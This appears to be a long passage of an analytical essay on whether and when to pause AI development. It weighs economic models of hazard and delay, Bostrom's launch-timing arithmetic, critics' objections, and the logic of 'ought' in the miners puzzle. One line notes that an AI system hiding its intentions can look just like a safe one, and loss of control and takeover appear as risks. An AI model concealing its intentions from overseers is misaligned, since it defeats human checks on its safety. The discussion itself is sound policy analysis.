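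How badly a pause could backfire depends on who pauses. In a reply to Nora Belrose's forum post *AI pause will likely backfire*, one critic objects that the post treats a pause as a temporary measure by some countries, whereas advocates of a pause intend it as a stop-gap on the way to international regulation. If every serious rival stopped, none could use the pause to overtake the others. Unused chips would still accumulate, and somebody would have to verify that everyone had stopped.

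### What a delay can buy

Whether a pause lowers the risk also depends on what people learn during it. The economist Li Gan (2026) models this unknown in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. In the model, a laboratory divides its computing power among customers, research that makes AI more capable, and research that makes it safer. The model covers the period from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that beats top human experts at virtually every mental task. It uses the judgement of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that at full speed this period would last 18 months and carry a 75% chance of people irreversibly losing control of AI.

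Gan measures danger as a *hazard*, the chance per month of a catastrophe given that none has happened yet:

hazard = [*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*) × speed] × *e*<sup>−*S*</sup>

Here *F* is how capable the best system is, and *S* is the stock of knowledge from safety research. The term with *h* is the danger of having such a system in the world at all, which accumulates each month. The term with *k* is the danger of moving to a stronger system. Going slowly does not reduce the total danger from these moves, since the laboratory reaches the same capability in the end, but it does increase the time spent living with each system. So in this model, if neither safety knowledge nor the laboratory's computing power grows in the meantime, going slowly can only add risk.

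If a month's pause produces new knowledge, it reduces the total hazard by roughly *mA* − *w*, where *m* is the knowledge gained in the month, *A* is the hazard still ahead and *w* is the hazard of keeping the present system for that month. At the start of the period, a month of ordinary safety research gives a reduction of 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or about 0.117, which is large relative to the total of 1.386. The reduction shrinks as the present system becomes more dangerous and less of the hazard lies ahead, and after month 15.9 a pause increases the total hazard.

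Gan calculates that a year's pause at the very beginning, with the freed computing power spent on safety research, lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 15%. But if safety research achieves nothing, holding capability research to a small fixed share of computing power raises the chance by 5.4 percentage points. Making researchers use older models, another proposed way to slow progress, raises it by 16.8 points.

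Even if safety research achieves nothing, a plain year's pause at the start lowers the risk by 4.7 percentage points, because the unused chips give the laboratory more computing power when it resumes and it passes through the dangerous levels faster. The same pause raises the risk if it begins after month 12.8. The benefit from unused chips reverses the usual worry about compute overhang, but only because Gan assumes that moving to a stronger system twice as fast is exactly twice as hazardous per month. He acknowledges that if speed is more dangerous than that, rapid catching up could cancel the benefit.

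Gan's main question is whether a regulator can guarantee both a ceiling on the monthly risk and a limit on delay. In his scenario, the hazard may not exceed about 0.049 a month, and no level of capability may arrive more than a year late. Without any safety knowledge, the last system's hazard would be about 57 times the ceiling, so researchers must halve it nearly six times. Even if all the computing power goes to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, for a total of 17.2 months. Development may last 30 months at most, so if safety research is less than 0.57 times as productive as Gan supposes, no rule can meet both limits.

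He does find a rule that works at 0.69 and above. The laboratory spends a year on safety research alone, then develops its systems at the original pace, using a smaller share of its much larger computing power. At 0.69, the remaining chance of catastrophe is 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years' service. If the regulator can rule out any productivity below the assumed value, another version of the rule reduces that loss to 4.1%.

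These results cannot show that a pause would help, because Gan assumes part of the benefit. He sets the productivity of safety research so that a year's pause in a simplified version of the model lowers the risk from 75% to 40%, the effect that the AI Futures Project expects from strict regulation. He also starts from a much higher risk than others estimate. He mentions a forecasting group that puts the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10%. The model is more useful for showing that the same measure can help or harm depending on when it starts and how much people learn.

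### When a rival keeps going

That model treats the rival only as a deadline. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026), a companion paper, adds a second country that starts six months behind and gets about 81% of its early progress from advances that spread from the leader. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less left to copy, so it needs twelve months to close the six-month gap.

If both countries race, the chance that either causes a catastrophe is 80%. A year's pause by the leader alone, with safety research continuing, lowers it to 29%, and a year's pause by both lowers it to 27%. So in this scenario, pausing alone lowers the chance almost as much as pausing together, up to the point where the follower catches up. A joint pause can last longer, and two years of it lower the chance to 7%. These figures assume that the danger from both countries ends as soon as one of them completes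 its development, perhaps because it uses its AI to protect everyone. If each country instead remains dangerous until it completes its own development, the chance with a two-year joint pause is 79%.

Some domestic rules increase the overall risk. A ceiling on monthly risk lowers the chance of a catastrophe from the leader's own systems from 75% to 65%, but when the follower is racing, it raises the chance of one from either country from 80% to 97%. Making researchers use older models lowers the leader's figure to 68% and raises the combined figure to 87%. Both rules slow the leader late in the period, when its systems are already very capable, and the follower draws level with much less safety knowledge. Setting aside a quarter of computing power for safety and 5% for capability research from the beginning lowers the combined figure to 41%. A legislator who looked only at her own country's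 companies would think all three rules reduce the danger.

A joint pause needs a way to detect cheating, since each country would gain by secretly continuing development. Gan gives each country a value of 2.5 if both keep the pause, 3.2 if it cheats and the other does not respond, and 1 for an open race, which is also what a cheat gets if the other finds out in time. Neither country gains by cheating if the chance of discovery in time is at least 0.7/2.2, or 32%. But because computing power keeps growing during the pause, a cheating follower would need twelve months to overtake the leader at the start, 8.6 after a year and 5.7 after two. Inspectors then have less time to detect cheating, so monitoring must become more intensive and more expensive. In Gan's example, it costs more than the agreement is worth to either country after month 18.9.

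If both countries also commit to the same safety research, and each can check that the other is doing it, the agreement lasts until month 25.5. Halving the cost of monitoring extends it to month 31.8, and doubling the cost rules out an agreement from the start. Gan chose the countries' values for illustration and says that no evidence guides some of them. His example also uses milder risks than his scenario does. With the scenario's risks, the leading country would at first rather keep waiting than restart the race if the other cheated, so its threat to restart would not deter cheating. An agreement is then possible only between months 6.1 and 10.4.

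### Hanson's case against pause rules

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that the rules could stay as limited as these models suppose. In *AI Pause Regs Look Risky* (Hanson 2026), he objects to the word "pause" because it suggests that reliable ways of controlling AI are on their way. He sees little reason to expect them soon, so rules that last until regulators stop worrying could last a very long time. The cost of getting AI to answer a fixed set of hard questions has fallen about tenfold a year, so more and more companies and countries will be able to afford powerful systems, and regulators will have to watch all of them. There is no clear line between AI and other software, so the rules might eventually cover most computing. Hanson thinks this would in effect require a world government.

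Hanson had already argued in *This Time Is Always Different* (2026) that regions which blocked big changes have on average done badly. He added that no committee given the power to hold up a change until it seems good has ever let the change through. At a *New York Times* DealBook panel in November, Dan Hendrycks called for a pause in training the most advanced systems. Max Hodak made a related objection, that a ban would take "an exhaustive surveillance state" (Constantin 2026, *DealBook AGI panel*).

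Hanson's other main point is that people learn to control things mostly by trying to control examples of them, so they would learn little about powerful AI while nobody was allowed to build it. This is a stronger objection to halting training than to delaying release, because during a halt researchers could study only existing models, and what they learned might not carry over to stronger ones. In Gan's first model, a year's pause at the start of the period lowers the chance of catastrophe by 44 percentage points instead of 60 if half the safety knowledge is lost as AI advances over the period.

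A reader of Hanson's September essay replied that a pause could help even without brilliant new insights. The reader thinks haste is making companies careless about precautions they already know, and expects nearly half the risk of an unregulated race to come from foolish mistakes. If that is right, a company could use a pause to apply those precautions. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Joe Carlsmith (2026) distinguishes between the ability to restrain AI development, progress in making it safe, and the ability to judge how risky it is. Hanson's point about learning concerns safety progress and risk assessment, but a halt could still prevent a dangerous system from existing for as long as the halt lasted.

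Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, rejects the fear that a halt would never end. She argues that people are unlikely to forget about AI if it is as valuable as its supporters think. She also considers the harm from too much regulation minuscule compared with the harm from too little. She likens those who disagree to a man on fire who won't let anyone put him out in case he can never get warm again. The comparison works only if the danger is as obvious as it is for the man on fire, and Hanson ends his essay by asking how bad and how pressing the danger really is.

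## What a pause costs if the systems are safe

In a 2007 video, Greg Craven, an Oregon high school science teacher, weighed doing too much about climate change against doing too little, much as Grace does for AI. He drew a four-cell grid, roughly as follows.

| | Climate change is a grave threat | It is not |
|---|---|---|
| Act | We pay heavily, and it was worth it | We pay heavily for nothing |
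| Do nothing | Economic, political, environmental and public-health disasters | Nothing is lost |

Craven pointed out that people can choose whether to act on climate change, but not whether the threat is real. He argued that the worst result of acting is a huge waste of money, perhaps even a worldwide depression, while the worst result of doing nothing is a list of disasters that includes a depression. He concluded that people should act even if they can't tell who is right about the climate.

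Acting does not dominate here, although the argument resembles an either-way argument. In the right-hand column, doing nothing is better by the whole cost of acting. Craven compares only the worst outcome in each row, as in maximin, and ignores how likely each column is.

The grid would therefore justify action against any imaginable threat. Craven raised this objection himself in a later video, using giant mutant space hamsters as the threat. Without traps, the hamsters would eat us if they came, whereas building traps would at worst waste money. He replied that people should also judge how likely a threat is by how trustworthy the sources on each side are. This does separate climate change from the hamsters, but it requires a judgment of probability, which the grid was supposed to make unnecessary.

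Another objection is that the grid understates how much harm acting could do. A severe depression kills people too. The top left cell also assumes that acting works. If it might fail, the worst result of acting is both a depression and a ruined climate, which is worse than a ruined climate alone, so comparing the worst results favours doing nothing. Likewise, the company's pause in the running example finds the fault only half the time, so its worst result is −102 if it pauses and −100 if it deploys.

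### The break-even probability

Let *c* be the loss from pausing if the systems are safe, *b* the gain from pausing if they are dangerous, and *p* the probability that they are dangerous. Pausing has the higher expected value if *pb* is greater than (1 − *p*)*c*, which is the case when *p* is above

*p*\* = *c* / (*c* + *b*)

This is the *break-even probability*. In the table comparing a pause with immediate deployment, *c* was 2 and *b* was 53, so *p*\* is 2/55, or about 3.6%. In that example, a delay lowers the value of pausing by the same amount in both columns, so any increase in *c* reduces *b* equally and their sum stays at 55.

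| Loss if safe (*c*) | Gain if dangerous (*b*) | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55 | 0 |
| 0.055 | 54.945 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 53 | 3.6% |
| 5 | 50 | 9.1% |
| 10 | 45 | 18.2% |

The size of the risk is irrelevant only in the top row, where any chance of danger is enough to justify the pause. A legislator who puts the risk at 25% favours the pause in every row, but one who puts it at one in a thousand favours it only if *c*, the value lost through delay, is below 0.055. That is about half of one per cent of the value of releasing safe systems, which is 10.

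So it still matters whether the loss is small. If the break-even probability is 3.6%, someone who puts the risk at 5% and someone who puts it at 50% can support the same pause without settling their disagreement. But they have to agree roughly on the ratio of *c* to *b*, and people disagree about that ratio at least as much as they do about the risk.

### Bostrom's surgery patient

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who did much to make people take the dangers of superintelligence seriously, argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that the loss from waiting is enormous. About 170,000 people die every day, or some 62 million a year. A superintelligence that did what people wanted might cure their diseases and reverse ageing. Bostrom compares building one to a risky operation on a patient who will die of heart disease without it, rather than to Russian roulette, as critics of the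 AI companies often do.

He takes a *person-affecting* view, which here means he counts only the interests of people already alive. He leaves future generations for later work, along with stranger questions such as whether AI systems have moral status.

His simplest model has two options, to launch superintelligence now or never to launch it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If the launch succeeds, Bostrom supposes that everyone will have the yearly death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for good, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. Launching therefore raises life expectancy if

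(1 − *p*) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any *p* below about 97%. The break-even formula gives the same figure. Never launching loses 1,360 years if the system is safe and gains 40 if it is dangerous, and 1,360/1,400 is 97%. In the running example a catastrophe is ten times as bad as a successful release is good. Bostrom's numbers make success 34 times as good as failure is bad, and this is why he tolerates so much more risk.

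The 97% depends heavily on what a very long life is worth. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the tolerable risk would be 33%, or 67% if life also became twice as good. Most people would refuse a coin toss between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately, so later in the paper Bostrom lets extra years count for less and less. He takes the size of this adjustment from health economics studies, and it lowers the tolerable risk only from 97% to about 93%. Caring less about the distant future has a much larger effect. If each year counts for 3% less than the one before, Bostrom's formulas imply that 40 years are worth the equivalent of 18 and 1,400 years the equivalent of 33, so the tolerable risk falls to about 44%.

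### How long to wait

Few people want a choice between now and never, and most of Bostrom's paper is about when to launch. Waiting gives researchers time to make the system safer, but people go on dying in the meantime. Let *p*<sub>0</sub> be the risk of launching today, *r* the rate at which safety research reduces it, *m*<sub>0</sub> the present death rate (1/40 a year) and *m*<sub>1</sub> the death rate after a successful launch (1/1,400). Life expectancy is then highest after a wait of

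*t*\* = (1/*r*) ln [ *p*<sub>0</sub>(*m*<sub>0</sub> + *r*) / (*m*<sub>0</sub> − *m*<sub>1</sub>) ]

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, it is best to launch at once. The formula gives these waits:

| Risk today | Falls by 1% a year | By 10% a year | By 50% a year | By 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | none | none | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | none | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
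| 50% | none | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 95% | 31 years | 15 years | 4.8 years | 2 years |

The best wait is long only if the risk starts high and falls at a moderate or slow pace. With a 50% risk that falls by 10% a year, for example, the best wait is 9.4 years, by which time the risk is down to 19% and about a fifth of the people now alive have died. The best wait is short if research is very fast, because the work is soon done, or very slow, because waiting achieves little. If a 50% risk falls by only 1% a year, a year's wait lowers it by half a percentage point, while 2.5% of people die.

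Discounting future years by 3% lengthens the best wait, because the centuries after a launch count for less. At 10% progress a year, the best wait rises from 8 months to 2.6 years if the starting risk is 20%, and from 9.4 to 11.3 years if it is 50%. If life after the launch is also twice as good, people lose more by waiting, so it is best to launch at once if the starting risk is 20%, and after 6.7 years if it is 50%.

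These waits are probably too short, even for someone who shares Bostrom's values. He assumes that people with an average of 40 years left have a 1 in 40 chance of dying every year. That would mean about 200 million deaths in the coming year, but at the current 170,000 deaths a day the total is 62 million, or about 0.75% of the world's population. The rate is lower than he assumes because most people alive today will die decades from now. Suppose the risk is 20% and falls by a tenth in a year. Waiting that year lowers everyone's chance of being killed by two percentage points, while fewer than one person in a hundred dies in the meantime, so the wait is clearly worthwhile. Under Bostrom's own condition, a death rate of 0.75% means waiting until the risk falls to about 6%, rather than 19%. The death rate will rise as today's population ages, but starting from a 20% risk, the best wait would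 still be years rather than 8 months.

Bostrom's later models no longer assume a steady pace of research. Researchers can study only weaker systems until superintelligence exists. Once it does, he expects a few weeks or months of very rapid progress, then about a year of fast progress, several years of moderate progress, and little after that. In these models, the best plan is usually to build the system, then pause for between a few months and a few years before general deployment, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth." In one scenario, where the technology would normally take five years to arrive, people do best to speed up development and launch after 1.3 years.

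On these assumptions, the company in the running example should pause, since it has already trained its systems, but halting training would be a mistake. In Gan's model the opposite timing is better, partly because keeping a very capable system is dangerous. Bostrom allows for that danger by doubling the death rate during the pause, which shortens the best pause only modestly. Neither has measured how fast safety research will go at each stage, so their disagreement reflects their different assumptions.

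Bostrom also considers a case in which nobody knows whether the initial risk is 1%, 99% or one of five values in between, and researchers test the system each time they have cut its risk by a fifth. The system fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk. The best policy is then to launch early if it keeps passing and to wait if it keeps failing. Like the checkpoint rule, this policy mainly reduces the loss in the "safe" column and depends on how good the tests are.

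The loss also differs from person to person. An 85-year-old may not survive a five-year pause, while a 20-year-old almost certainly will. Bostrom concludes that people who are old, sick or poor should generally want an earlier launch, and that a policy giving extra weight to the worst off should aim for one. Better medicine would favour a later launch. If researchers found a way to cut deaths from ageing by 90% within five years without superintelligence, people could wait 50 years with a smaller risk of dying than a ten-year wait carries now.

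### Future generations and consent

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Full speed ahead!*, calls the position he finds in Bostrom's paper abhorrent. His main complaint is that Bostrom considers only people alive today, although Bostrom's earlier work on the vast number of people who might live in the future helped found *longtermism*, the view that protecting the long-term future is a leading moral priority. Bostrom does say that he has left out future generations and that his results do not support any particular policy. Häggström regards these disclaimers as an excuse prepared in advance. He thinks that readers will remember the case for speed and that Bostrom can point to the disclaimers when someone objects.

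Häggström also doubts that living people have the preferences the model assigns to them. He expects that an average person would refuse even a 1% chance of everybody being killed in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. He cites no survey, but the objection doesn't depend on an exact figure. People care about their grandchildren, and about whether humanity continues at all. Bostrom suggests that young people's concern for their parents roughly cancels old people's concern for their grandchildren, but this covers only relatives who are already alive.

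Finally, Häggström says nobody should take such a gamble without the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's people. A patient can accept the risks of his own operation, but here a few companies would be deciding for everyone.

Averaging life expectancy causes a further problem. Bostrom notes that one can also read *p* as the expected share of humanity that a launch would kill. If a system were certain to kill 96 of every 100 people and give the other four 1,400 years each, average life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 56. Under the simple model, people should launch that system, but hardly anyone would agree.

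Counting future generations makes the best wait much longer. Damon Binder's *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021) has the same structure as Bostrom's timing model, in which people wait while the risk of deployment falls, and something else may kill them in the meantime. Binder replaces the chance that a given person dies with the chance that some other disaster wipes out humanity, which he puts at 0.1% a year for illustration. If the deployment risk falls by 10% a year, it is best to launch when the risk reaches about 1%. Starting from 20%, that takes 29 years, compared with the 8 months in Bostrom's table. Binder remarks that people who care mainly about their own survival will accept larger risks than are best for humanity.

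Bostrom himself reached a far more extreme result in 2003, when he calculated that a utilitarian who counts all future people equally should accept a delay in technology of more than ten million years to cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point. At that rate, a one-year pause is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than one in a billion. For such a utilitarian, *c* is so close to zero that the either-way argument nearly works.

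But this is true only of a temporary pause. If a good long-term future depends on superintelligence, never building it would be almost as great a loss as extinction. The more someone cares about future generations, the less harmful a temporary pause is by their own values, and the more harmful a permanent one is.

### Whether a pause would end

Some past moratoriums were lifted, but others became permanent. Biologists halted certain experiments with recombinant DNA in 1974 and resumed them soon afterwards under safety rules. In 2014 the American government stopped funding some research on making viruses more dangerous, and it lifted the ban three years later. But Germany shut its oldest nuclear reactors for a planned three months after the Fukushima accident in 2011, and they never reopened.

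How long an AI pause would last depends largely on the conditions for resuming work. If developers had to prove that their systems were safe, it might last for decades, because a system that hides its intentions can look just like a safe one. The compute overhang would also grow as the pause continued, giving people more reason to extend it.

Bostrom describes how a pause could become permanent without anybody intending it. A government might keep postponing the launch, just as a swimmer who has resolved to get into cold water always prefers to do it a little later. This could happen even if everyone's preferences stayed consistent over time. If the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, each new group will prefer to wait a few more decades. Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent this, unless a single country or an international body controlled the timing.

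An essay by wolajacy (2026), *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have*, gives an economic reason instead. wolajacy attributes AI progress to steadily improving chips and enormous growth in investment, and argues that the investment depends on momentum. A pause would therefore frighten investors away and probably bring on an "AI winter", a long period in which few people fund the field, leaving only better chips to drive progress. wolajacy considers never developing superintelligence worse than a moderate risk to human existence, and thinks the present may be the best chance anyone will get to develop it.

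This shows at most that a pause could be long. Better chips would keep making AI cheaper to build, and investors who left because of a ban might return when governments lifted it.

Grace thinks that people who fear a permanent halt trust later generations too little. In her view, they would accept huge losses now so that the present generation makes the decision, even though later ones could restart AI themselves. Her claim that over-regulation does little harm by comparison includes badly designed rules, because she expects that they would usually slow AI down by accident. But this overlooks rules that make AI more dangerous, such as a pause that exempts the armed forces. Bostrom fears that such a pause would shift development towards destructive uses and away from public oversight.

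Some arithmetic shows how much the case for a pause depends on whether the pause would end. Here *q* is the chance that a one-year pause never ends, and a pause that does end is again assumed to halve the danger. In the running example, never releasing the systems is worth 0. The calculation with Bostrom's values uses 1,400 years for a successful launch, 0 for a failed one and 40 for no launch at all, along with his death rate during the year's wait. The break-even probabilities are as follows.

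| Chance that the pause never ends (*q*) | Running example | Bostrom's values |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.6% | 4.7% |
| 10% | 4.6% | 21% |
| 50% | 7.3% | 66% |
| 100% | 9.1% | 97% |

With the values in the running example, Grace is right that stopping for too long is the smaller mistake. Even a pause that was certain to be permanent would be justified at a risk of 10%. With Bostrom's values, a one-in-ten chance that the pause is permanent raises the break-even probability from under 5% to 21%, so Grace's view about the harm of over-regulation then depends on her view that a halt would end. It also depends on this for someone who cares mainly about future generations and thinks a good future requires superintelligence. The same one-in-ten chance raises that person's break-even probability from almost nothing to 18%.

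The chance that a pause becomes permanent depends on who pauses. Bostrom observes that if the leading company pauses alone, its pause ends when a competitor catches up. A government moratorium can last longer, especially if it grows out of a political movement that treats superintelligence as unthinkable. He thinks a strictly enforced worldwide ban is the most likely to become permanent, because nobody could continue anywhere else. This is a problem for supporters of a joint pause, which is effective because it keeps anyone from racing ahead. Bostrom suggests that the United States and China could instead suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors checking that their biggest data centres are idle.

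Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, wants governments to build ways of slowing AI down that they could use if stronger evidence of danger appears. This would make an unnecessary pause less likely. He thinks a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would restrain AI a good deal, even though delay harms people alive today. But he expects countries to find it harder to agree on how to approve new systems than on how to stop development, because their inspectors might need to see other countries' algorithms and other secrets. If countries pause before they agree on how to approve new systems, they will have no agreed way to end the pause.

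## When each danger calls for a different action

Some people who worry about AI fear that careless companies will lose control of their systems. Others fear that one company or government will use AI to seize power. An either-way argument needs a single action that is right for both dangers. Agreeing that governments ought to do something about either danger is not enough, because the right response may differ between them.

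Two claims are easy to confuse here:

- In every state, some safety action is warranted.
- Some one safety action is warranted in every state.

Let *W*(*a*, *s*) mean that action *a* is warranted in state *s*, in the sense that someone who knew she was in *s* should choose *a*. If ∀ stands for "for every" and ∃ for "there is at least one", the claims become

∀*s* ∃*a* *W*(*a*, *s*)

∃*a* ∀*s* *W*(*a*, *s*)

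The claim that begins with ∃ implies the one that begins with ∀, but not vice versa. Every guest in a hotel has a key that opens her room, but there may be no key that opens every room. Similarly, suppose a patient has one of two infections, and the cure for each would kill someone who had the other. There is a right drug for each infection, but no single drug is right for both.

Logicians call this mistake a *quantifier shift*. An either-way argument depends on the claim that a single action is best whatever the danger, because its second premise compares the same action with the alternatives under every possible danger.

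### Ten miners and two shafts

When a different action is best in each state, the right choice can be an action that is best in none of them. The case that shows this goes back to a footnote in Donald Regan's *Utilitarianism and Cooperation* (1980). In Parfit's *What We Together Do* (1988), rescuers choose among three floodgates. *Ifs and Oughts* (Kolodny and MacFarlane 2010) gives them sandbags instead, and later papers mostly follow this version. In the sandbag version, floodwater is about to reach ten miners, who are all in shaft A or all in shaft B. The rescuers do not know which, and they have only enough sandbags to block one shaft. If they block one, all the water runs into the other. If they block neither, each shaft half fills and the lowest miner drowns.

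| | Miners in shaft A | Miners in shaft B |
|---|---|---|
| Block shaft A | 10 survive | 0 survive |
| Block shaft B | 0 survive | 10 survive |
| Block neither | 9 survive | 9 survive |

If the two shafts are equally likely, blocking either one saves five miners on average and blocking neither saves nine. The rescuers should therefore block neither, although it is not the best action in either column. Blocking shaft A saves more miners on average only if they are more than 90% likely to be there.

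No row in the rescuers' table dominates the others. Their problem differs from the smoker's because their choice does not affect where the miners are. The table also includes all the relevant downsides.

Parfit calls an act *objectively* right if someone ought to do it given all the relevant facts, and *subjectively* right if she ought to do it given what she has reason to believe. Blocking neither shaft is subjectively right, even though the rescuers can be certain that it is objectively wrong. So they should not choose whatever is most likely to be objectively right, because that rule would exclude the only action that is sure to save nine people.

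### "Block a shaft" and "regulate"

The quantifier shift is easy to notice when the actions have names like "block shaft A". Charlow gives a variant that hides it:

1. If the miners are in shaft A, blocking a shaft is best.
2. If the miners are in shaft B, blocking a shaft is best.
3. So blocking a shaft is best.

Rescuers who acted on line 3 would have an even chance of drowning all ten miners. The argument makes one action look best in every state because it now uses the same phrase in both cases.

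Charlow thinks line 3 is true in one sense. The best future open to the rescuers does include a blocked shaft, and a fully informed adviser would recommend blocking one. He calls this *primary* preferability and distinguishes it from *deliberative* preferability, which concerns what people should choose given what they know. He illustrates the difference with Allan Gibbard's example of someone lost in the woods without a map or compass. An informed adviser would send her towards her car, but since she doesn't know where it is, she should follow a standard strategy for getting out of a wood, such as always walking downhill.

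For Charlow, primary preferability leads to deliberative preferability only if the preferable thing is a particular action that the person can choose. "Blocking a shaft" is not, because the rescuers can do it only by blocking A or by blocking B.

"Regulate" can hide the same error. If one danger calls for fewer AI developers and another for more, a campaigner can truthfully say that regulation is best in both cases. But legislators have to vote on a particular bill, and one bill can't both reduce and increase the number of developers. "Strong governance" and "taking safety seriously" are equally vague. Even "slow down" can mean holding back a finished system or stopping the training of the next one.

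One can check for this error by replacing the vague phrase with an action a person could take without knowing which state she is in, then going through the columns again. A measure that depends on evidence, such as a checkpoint rule, passes this check.

### Proof by cases with "ought"

The miners also raise a problem about the logic of the word "ought". Kolodny and MacFarlane point out that the first four of these statements all seem true, and that the last seems to follow from lines 2, 3 and 4:

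1. We ought to block neither shaft.
2. If the miners are in shaft A, that is the shaft we ought to block.
3. If they are in shaft B, we ought to block that one.
4. The miners are in shaft A or in shaft B.
5. So either we ought to block shaft A or we ought to block shaft B.

Line 5 contradicts line 1. The argument reaches line 5 through a *proof by cases*, which infers a conclusion because it follows from each of several possibilities, one of which must hold. Suppose the miners are in shaft A. By line 2 and modus ponens, we ought to block shaft A, so line 5 is true. Suppose instead they are in shaft B. By line 3, we ought to block shaft B, so line 5 is also true. Either-way arguments in ordinary language often have this form, such as "if the systems are dangerous we ought to pause, and if they are safe we ought to pause, so we ought to pause." If proof by cases fails for the miners, it may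 also fail for this argument.

A shorter and even stranger argument goes from the premises that we ought not to block shaft A, and that we ought to block it if the miners are there, to the conclusion that they aren't there. But we can't find out where the miners are by thinking about what we ought to do. Similarly, a legislator might believe that on present evidence governments ought not to halt AI development, and also that they ought to halt it if the next system will kill everyone. It would be absurd for her to conclude from this that the next system will not kill everyone.

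Kolodny and MacFarlane respond by rejecting modus ponens for sentences like these. In their view, whether an "ought" sentence is true depends on a body of information, and an "if" clause temporarily adds to that information. Line 2 is true because blocking shaft A is right for someone whose information includes that the miners are there. But if the miners are there and we don't know it, it is still false that we ought to block shaft A. Modus ponens remains safe when we know that the "if" clause is true, or when the conclusion does not depend on what anyone knows. For example, if the miners would have a jackhammer in shaft A and a blowtorch in shaft B, and they are in one of the two shafts, then they certainly have one tool or the other.

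On this view, a regulator who has found that the systems are dangerous can infer "we ought to pause" from "if they are dangerous, we ought to pause", but one who merely supposes it for the sake of argument cannot. It is also not enough that the same "ought" sentence is true in both cases, since "we ought to block at least one shaft" meets that condition. A sound either-way argument therefore needs dominance, independence and an action that somebody can choose, in addition to its "if" and "ought" premises.

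Willer (2012), in *A Remark on Iffy Oughts*, keeps modus ponens but gives up the assumption that adding a premise to an argument never removes a conclusion. Logicians call a logic without this assumption *nonmonotonic*. For Willer, each premise adds to the information we use to judge the lines after it. On the rescuers' actual information, it is false that they ought to block shaft A, but it becomes true once we suppose that the miners are in shaft A. Because we can't carry that denial over into the supposition, the shorter argument never reaches a contradiction.

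On Willer's account, the longer argument fails because proof by cases is invalid for conditionals with "ought". The conclusion in each case depends on supposing information that the rescuers do not have, so they lose it when they drop the supposition. This diagnosis affects the either-way argument most directly, since it puts the fault in the step from "in either case" to "so". Willer also argues that his logic fits Kolodny and MacFarlane's theory better than their own logic does, because if an "if" clause adds to our information, a premise should too.

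*Subjectivists* hold that what people ought to do depends on what they know. They can keep all the usual rules of logic because they deny lines 2 and 3. In *The Case of the Miners*, Andrić (2013) imagines that the rescuers guess, block shaft A and find the miners alive there. He holds that they still acted wrongly, because they took an irresponsible risk with ten lives. He also contrasts Oedipus with rescuers who block neither shaft. Oedipus judged that he had acted wrongly once he learned that the man he had killed was his father, but these rescuers would still think they had acted rightly after learning where the miners were. Andrić thinks lines 2 and 3 sound true because we take them to be about what would be the best thing to *happen*.

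For a subjectivist, then, "if the systems are dangerous, we ought to pause" is false if the systems are dangerous but pausing is not right on present information. She can be sure of both conditionals only if she is already sure that we ought to pause, so arguing from the two cases gives her no further reason to believe it. "If we *know* that they are dangerous, we ought to pause" is more plausible, but then the cases no longer cover every possibility, because we may not know whether the systems are dangerous or safe.

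Kolodny and MacFarlane object that subjectivism cannot make sense of advice. If an adviser who knows where the miners are says "No, you ought to block shaft A", she is disagreeing with the rescuers, not describing their evidence, which she knows supports blocking neither. Kolodny and MacFarlane also argue that distinguishing an objective sense of "ought" from a subjective one does not solve the problem. They describe an adviser who doesn't know where the miners are but understands how the water will flow. If the rescuers leave both shafts open, a wall will collapse and send all the water into shaft B. If they block shaft A, the sandbags will eventually give way and the water will divide evenly. So she tells them to block shaft A, which will save nine. This is neither the best action given all the facts nor the best on the rescuers' evidence. The example also shows that people can learn what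 to do without learning which situation they are in. In AI policy, evidence about how well a measure works could likewise change what governments ought to do, even if nobody has found out which danger is real.

Ramiro Caso gives the most recent diagnosis in *A Partition-Based Semantics for Deontic Modals* (2026). He agrees that modus ponens fails but wants to keep a more standard theory, on which people ought to do whatever they do in the best situations their information leaves open. Without changes, this theory gives the wrong answer about the miners. In the best situations, the rescuers block whichever shaft the miners are in, but "blocking the right shaft" is not something they can decide to do.

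Caso therefore groups the possible situations by what the rescuers do in them, and does not rank any situation above another in the same group. The situations in which they block shaft A form a single group, which includes both a perfect rescue and ten deaths. Blocking neither shaft ranks first because it guarantees that nine survive. This builds Charlow's point about available actions into the meaning of "ought". A legislator who does not know which danger is real cannot say she ought to "regulate in whatever way the real danger requires".

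Caso's formal rule can conflict with the expected values he uses to illustrate it. The rule ranks actions only by what they are certain to achieve. If the miners were 99% likely to be in shaft A, blocking it would save 9.9 of them on average, but the rule would still rank blocking neither shaft first. So the rule gives the right answer in the original case but not in every version of it, because a shaft should be blocked if the miners are likely enough to be in it.

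### One developer or many

The two fears about AI at the start of this section can produce the same pattern as the miners example. Suppose governments can put the most powerful AI development into one central project, leave it spread among many rival companies, or license a few companies and send inspectors into each. With many developers, there are more chances for a careless one to cause a disaster. A single project avoids that, but if the people who control it try to seize power, no rival is strong enough to stop them. In the illustrative values below, 10 is again a good result and −100 a catastrophe.

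| | Careless developers are the danger | One developer's seizure of power is the danger |
|---|---|---|
| One central project | 10 | −100 |
| Many rival developers | −100 | 10 |
| A few licensed developers | 4 | 4 |

No measure is best in both columns. If the dangers are equally likely, licensing is by far the best choice, with an expected value of 4, compared with −45 for each of the central project and the rival developers. Someone who argued that "changing how many companies may develop AI" is warranted either way would repeat the mistake about blocking a shaft, because one danger calls for fewer companies and the other calls for more.

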